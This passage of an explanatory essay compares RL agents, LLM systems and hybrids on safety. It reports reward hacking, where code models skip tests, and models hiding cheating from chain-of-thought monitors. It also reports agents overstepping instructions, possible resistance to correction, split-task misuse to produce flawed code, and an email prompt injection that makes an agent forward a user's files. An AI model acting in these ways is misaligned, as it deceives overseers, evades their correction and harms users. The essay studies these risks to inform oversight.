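The formula doesn't include the reasoning that leads to the answer, so a misleading chain of thought earns the same reward as an honest one if both reach the same answer.

After OpenAI introduced its o1 and o3 reasoning models in late 2024, some critics warned that training with reinforcement learning (RL) would undo what made LLMs relatively safe. They argued that training a model only to predict the next word does little to encourage planning ahead or deception, whereas RL rewards whatever strategy works and doesn't limit the model to human ability.

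Others replied that RL could make reasoning easier to inspect. Suppose a small model learns through RL to solve (6 + 2) mod 5 by writing out the steps, while a much larger model learns to give the answer, 3, without writing any. If both are equally good at such problems, people can see more of the small model's work. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since RL can make a given model riskier and still be a safer way to reach a given level of ability than building a bigger model that doesn't write out its steps.

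RL has already caused the same problem in language models as it did with the Lego bricks. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker, who had also led the work on VPT, described a reasoning model they were training to write code. The instructions said in plain English what the user wanted, but the reward came from automated tests, and the model sometimes learned to make the program exit early or skip the tests so that it appeared to pass.

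OpenAI's 2026 reports describe cases in which its own agents overstepped their instructions, sometimes by treating a routine request as permission for something nobody had intended. These cases show that a goal stated in words can leave a capable agent room to do harm, as Byrnes would expect. Because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, they don't show how often this happens.

How much of Byrnes's argument applies to LLMs depends on how much of their ability comes from RL. He thinks it still comes overwhelmingly from imitation, and *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* discusses his description of RL as a "thin layer" of consequentialism on top. But *Foom & Doom 2* says many reasons for feeling good about LLMs have become less applicable over time.

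Byrnes expects the layer to thicken or a different kind of AI to take over. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented language, science and industry. He thinks today's LLMs would fail to do the same, because they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and only a test of what works could keep them on track for so long. Over the centuries, that test would matter more and the original human text less.

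A commenter objected that people also keep ideas because they work, without becoming ruthless. The commenter suggested that an LLM that began by imitating people might keep something like their social instincts as it learned to invent. Byrnes replied that LLMs can imitate someone before and after a month of study, but haven't learned the general process that takes a person from one to the other. The Navier–Stokes proof makes this reply less convincing for mathematics, though it took days rather than centuries. The commenter may still be right, but nobody yet knows how much RL a model can undergo before it loses its human-like habits.

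### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

If RL can give a model unwanted goals, it matters more that people can notice them in its chain of thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of a 2023 study in which models chose an answer because the prompt hinted at it, then gave reasons that didn't mention the hint. They weren't very worried, because GPT-4 hadn't done this when they tried it and a language agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints.

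Newer reasoning models had the same fault. In 2025 Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Anthropic then trained models in environments with a deliberate flaw that let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

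Baker and colleagues got more encouraging results with their code-writing model. A second model that read its chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised the code-writing model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. The penalty applied only to thoughts that the monitor noticed, so this is another form of the lie-detection problem described earlier.

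The two sets of results differ partly because a model can follow a hint without writing out its reasoning, but may need many steps to get around a complicated set of tests. Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with harmful tasks so hard that models had to reason in writing to complete them. The models had trouble hiding what they were doing unless they got substantial help. People who read chains of thought are therefore more likely to catch a scheme that takes many steps than a simple bias.

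Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations reached a similar view in a joint paper that July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. More RL could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its answers. New designs might let models reason in vectors without writing anything. The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release it.

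OpenAI published a large set of such measurements in December 2025. Most leading models were fairly but not perfectly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. RL at the scale then in use didn't seem to make it much harder. In 2026 a set of tests called CoT-Control measured whether models could reason in a certain way on request, for example without using a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this less than 3% of the time in its chain of thought, compared with about 62% in its final answers. A model with so little control over its reasoning will probably find it hard to disguise a plan there.

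This evidence counts against the prediction that RL would quickly make reasoning unreadable. But the models are at least about a year old, and developers have since used much more RL. Companies also often keep the full chain of thought private, so outsiders have to trust the companies' own monitoring.

There is a further reason to doubt the explanations that hybrids give for their actions. SIMA 2 learned to explain itself partly from reasons that Gemini Pro had made up for human players' actions. Those reasons didn't cause the actions, so SIMA 2 might have learned to produce good explanations without learning to act on them. Its later practice may have connected its explanations more closely to its actions, but its published results don't measure this.

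### When each part is safe alone

Inspecting each part of a system separately can miss things that the parts would only do in combination. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed how someone could exploit this. A strong model may refuse to write malicious code but solve a difficult, harmless part of the task, and a weak model that is less likely to refuse can do the rest. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either model alone.

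Combining abilities can also cause harm when the user means none. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 about agents that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages. Each ability is useful and fairly safe alone. An agent with all three might open an email containing hidden instructions to forward the user's files to the sender, and obey them. This can happen without any part malfunctioning, even if the user only wanted to tidy an inbox.

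Adding a safety monitor can also help less than you would expect from its error rate. Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous once in 100 tasks and the monitor misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in 10,000 tasks. But if both run on the same model, they may fail to recognize the same dangers. In the worst case, the monitor misses every dangerous plan, and one still gets through every 100 tasks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested using an older model as the monitor, which would probably make shared mistakes less common, though an older model might not understand a much newer one's plans.

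Developers therefore have to test the whole system as well as its parts, and test it again whenever they add a tool. This affects the integration route most, because that route progresses by adding parts. An agent made as a single network avoids some of these risks, but people have fewer places to look inside it.

### Reading and correcting an agent

From-scratch agents are hard to read for a different reason: an agent that has never learned language has no chain of thought. Dreamer 4's developers can turn the futures it predicts into pictures, but a picture of a diamond doesn't show why the agent values diamonds. Cannell expects that once his agents have learned to talk, they will have an inner monologue that judges could follow. Byrnes supports the idea but points out that his own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that only he understands.

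Byrnes also doubts that interpretability tools could keep up with a brain-like AGI, which might have millions of learned concepts that change as it runs. Developers would have to keep pausing it to inspect it again, while a less careful competitor let its AGI run at full speed. Keeping up with an LLM is easier because its weights normally stay fixed during use, but that advantage would shrink if developers got LLMs to learn continually.

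The owner of an LLM system can correct some faults within minutes by rewriting its instructions, deleting a false note or removing a tool. Changing a habit that the model learned in training takes more training, which may alter other behaviour too. A from-scratch agent may have no instructions to edit. Its developers would then have to change the reward and retrain it, and it might still value what the old reward taught it to value. Any agent that cares enough about distant outcomes would also have a reason to resist correction, because correction would make it less likely to achieve its present goals.

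The table compares the kinds of system that exist now. If anyone built Cannell's altruistic agent, it would belong in the first column but might be much easier to trust than the existing systems there.

| | From-scratch RL agents | LLM systems | Hybrids such as SIMA 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of goals | A reward or built-in motive that programmers write | Human text, further training and written instructions | The same as LLM systems, plus recorded play and rewards for completing tasks |
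| Readability | No written reasoning, though developers can sometimes view the futures an agent predicts | Written reasoning, which is most revealing on tasks too hard to do without it | Written reasoning for plans, but little insight into fast movements |
| Outside knowledge | Only what their worlds contain | Much of what people have written, including how they test AI | Much the same as LLM systems, even inside a simulated world |
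| Ease of correction | Developers must change the reward and retrain | Instructions, notes and tools are quick to change, but trained habits are not | Instructions are quick to change, but physical skills need more practice |
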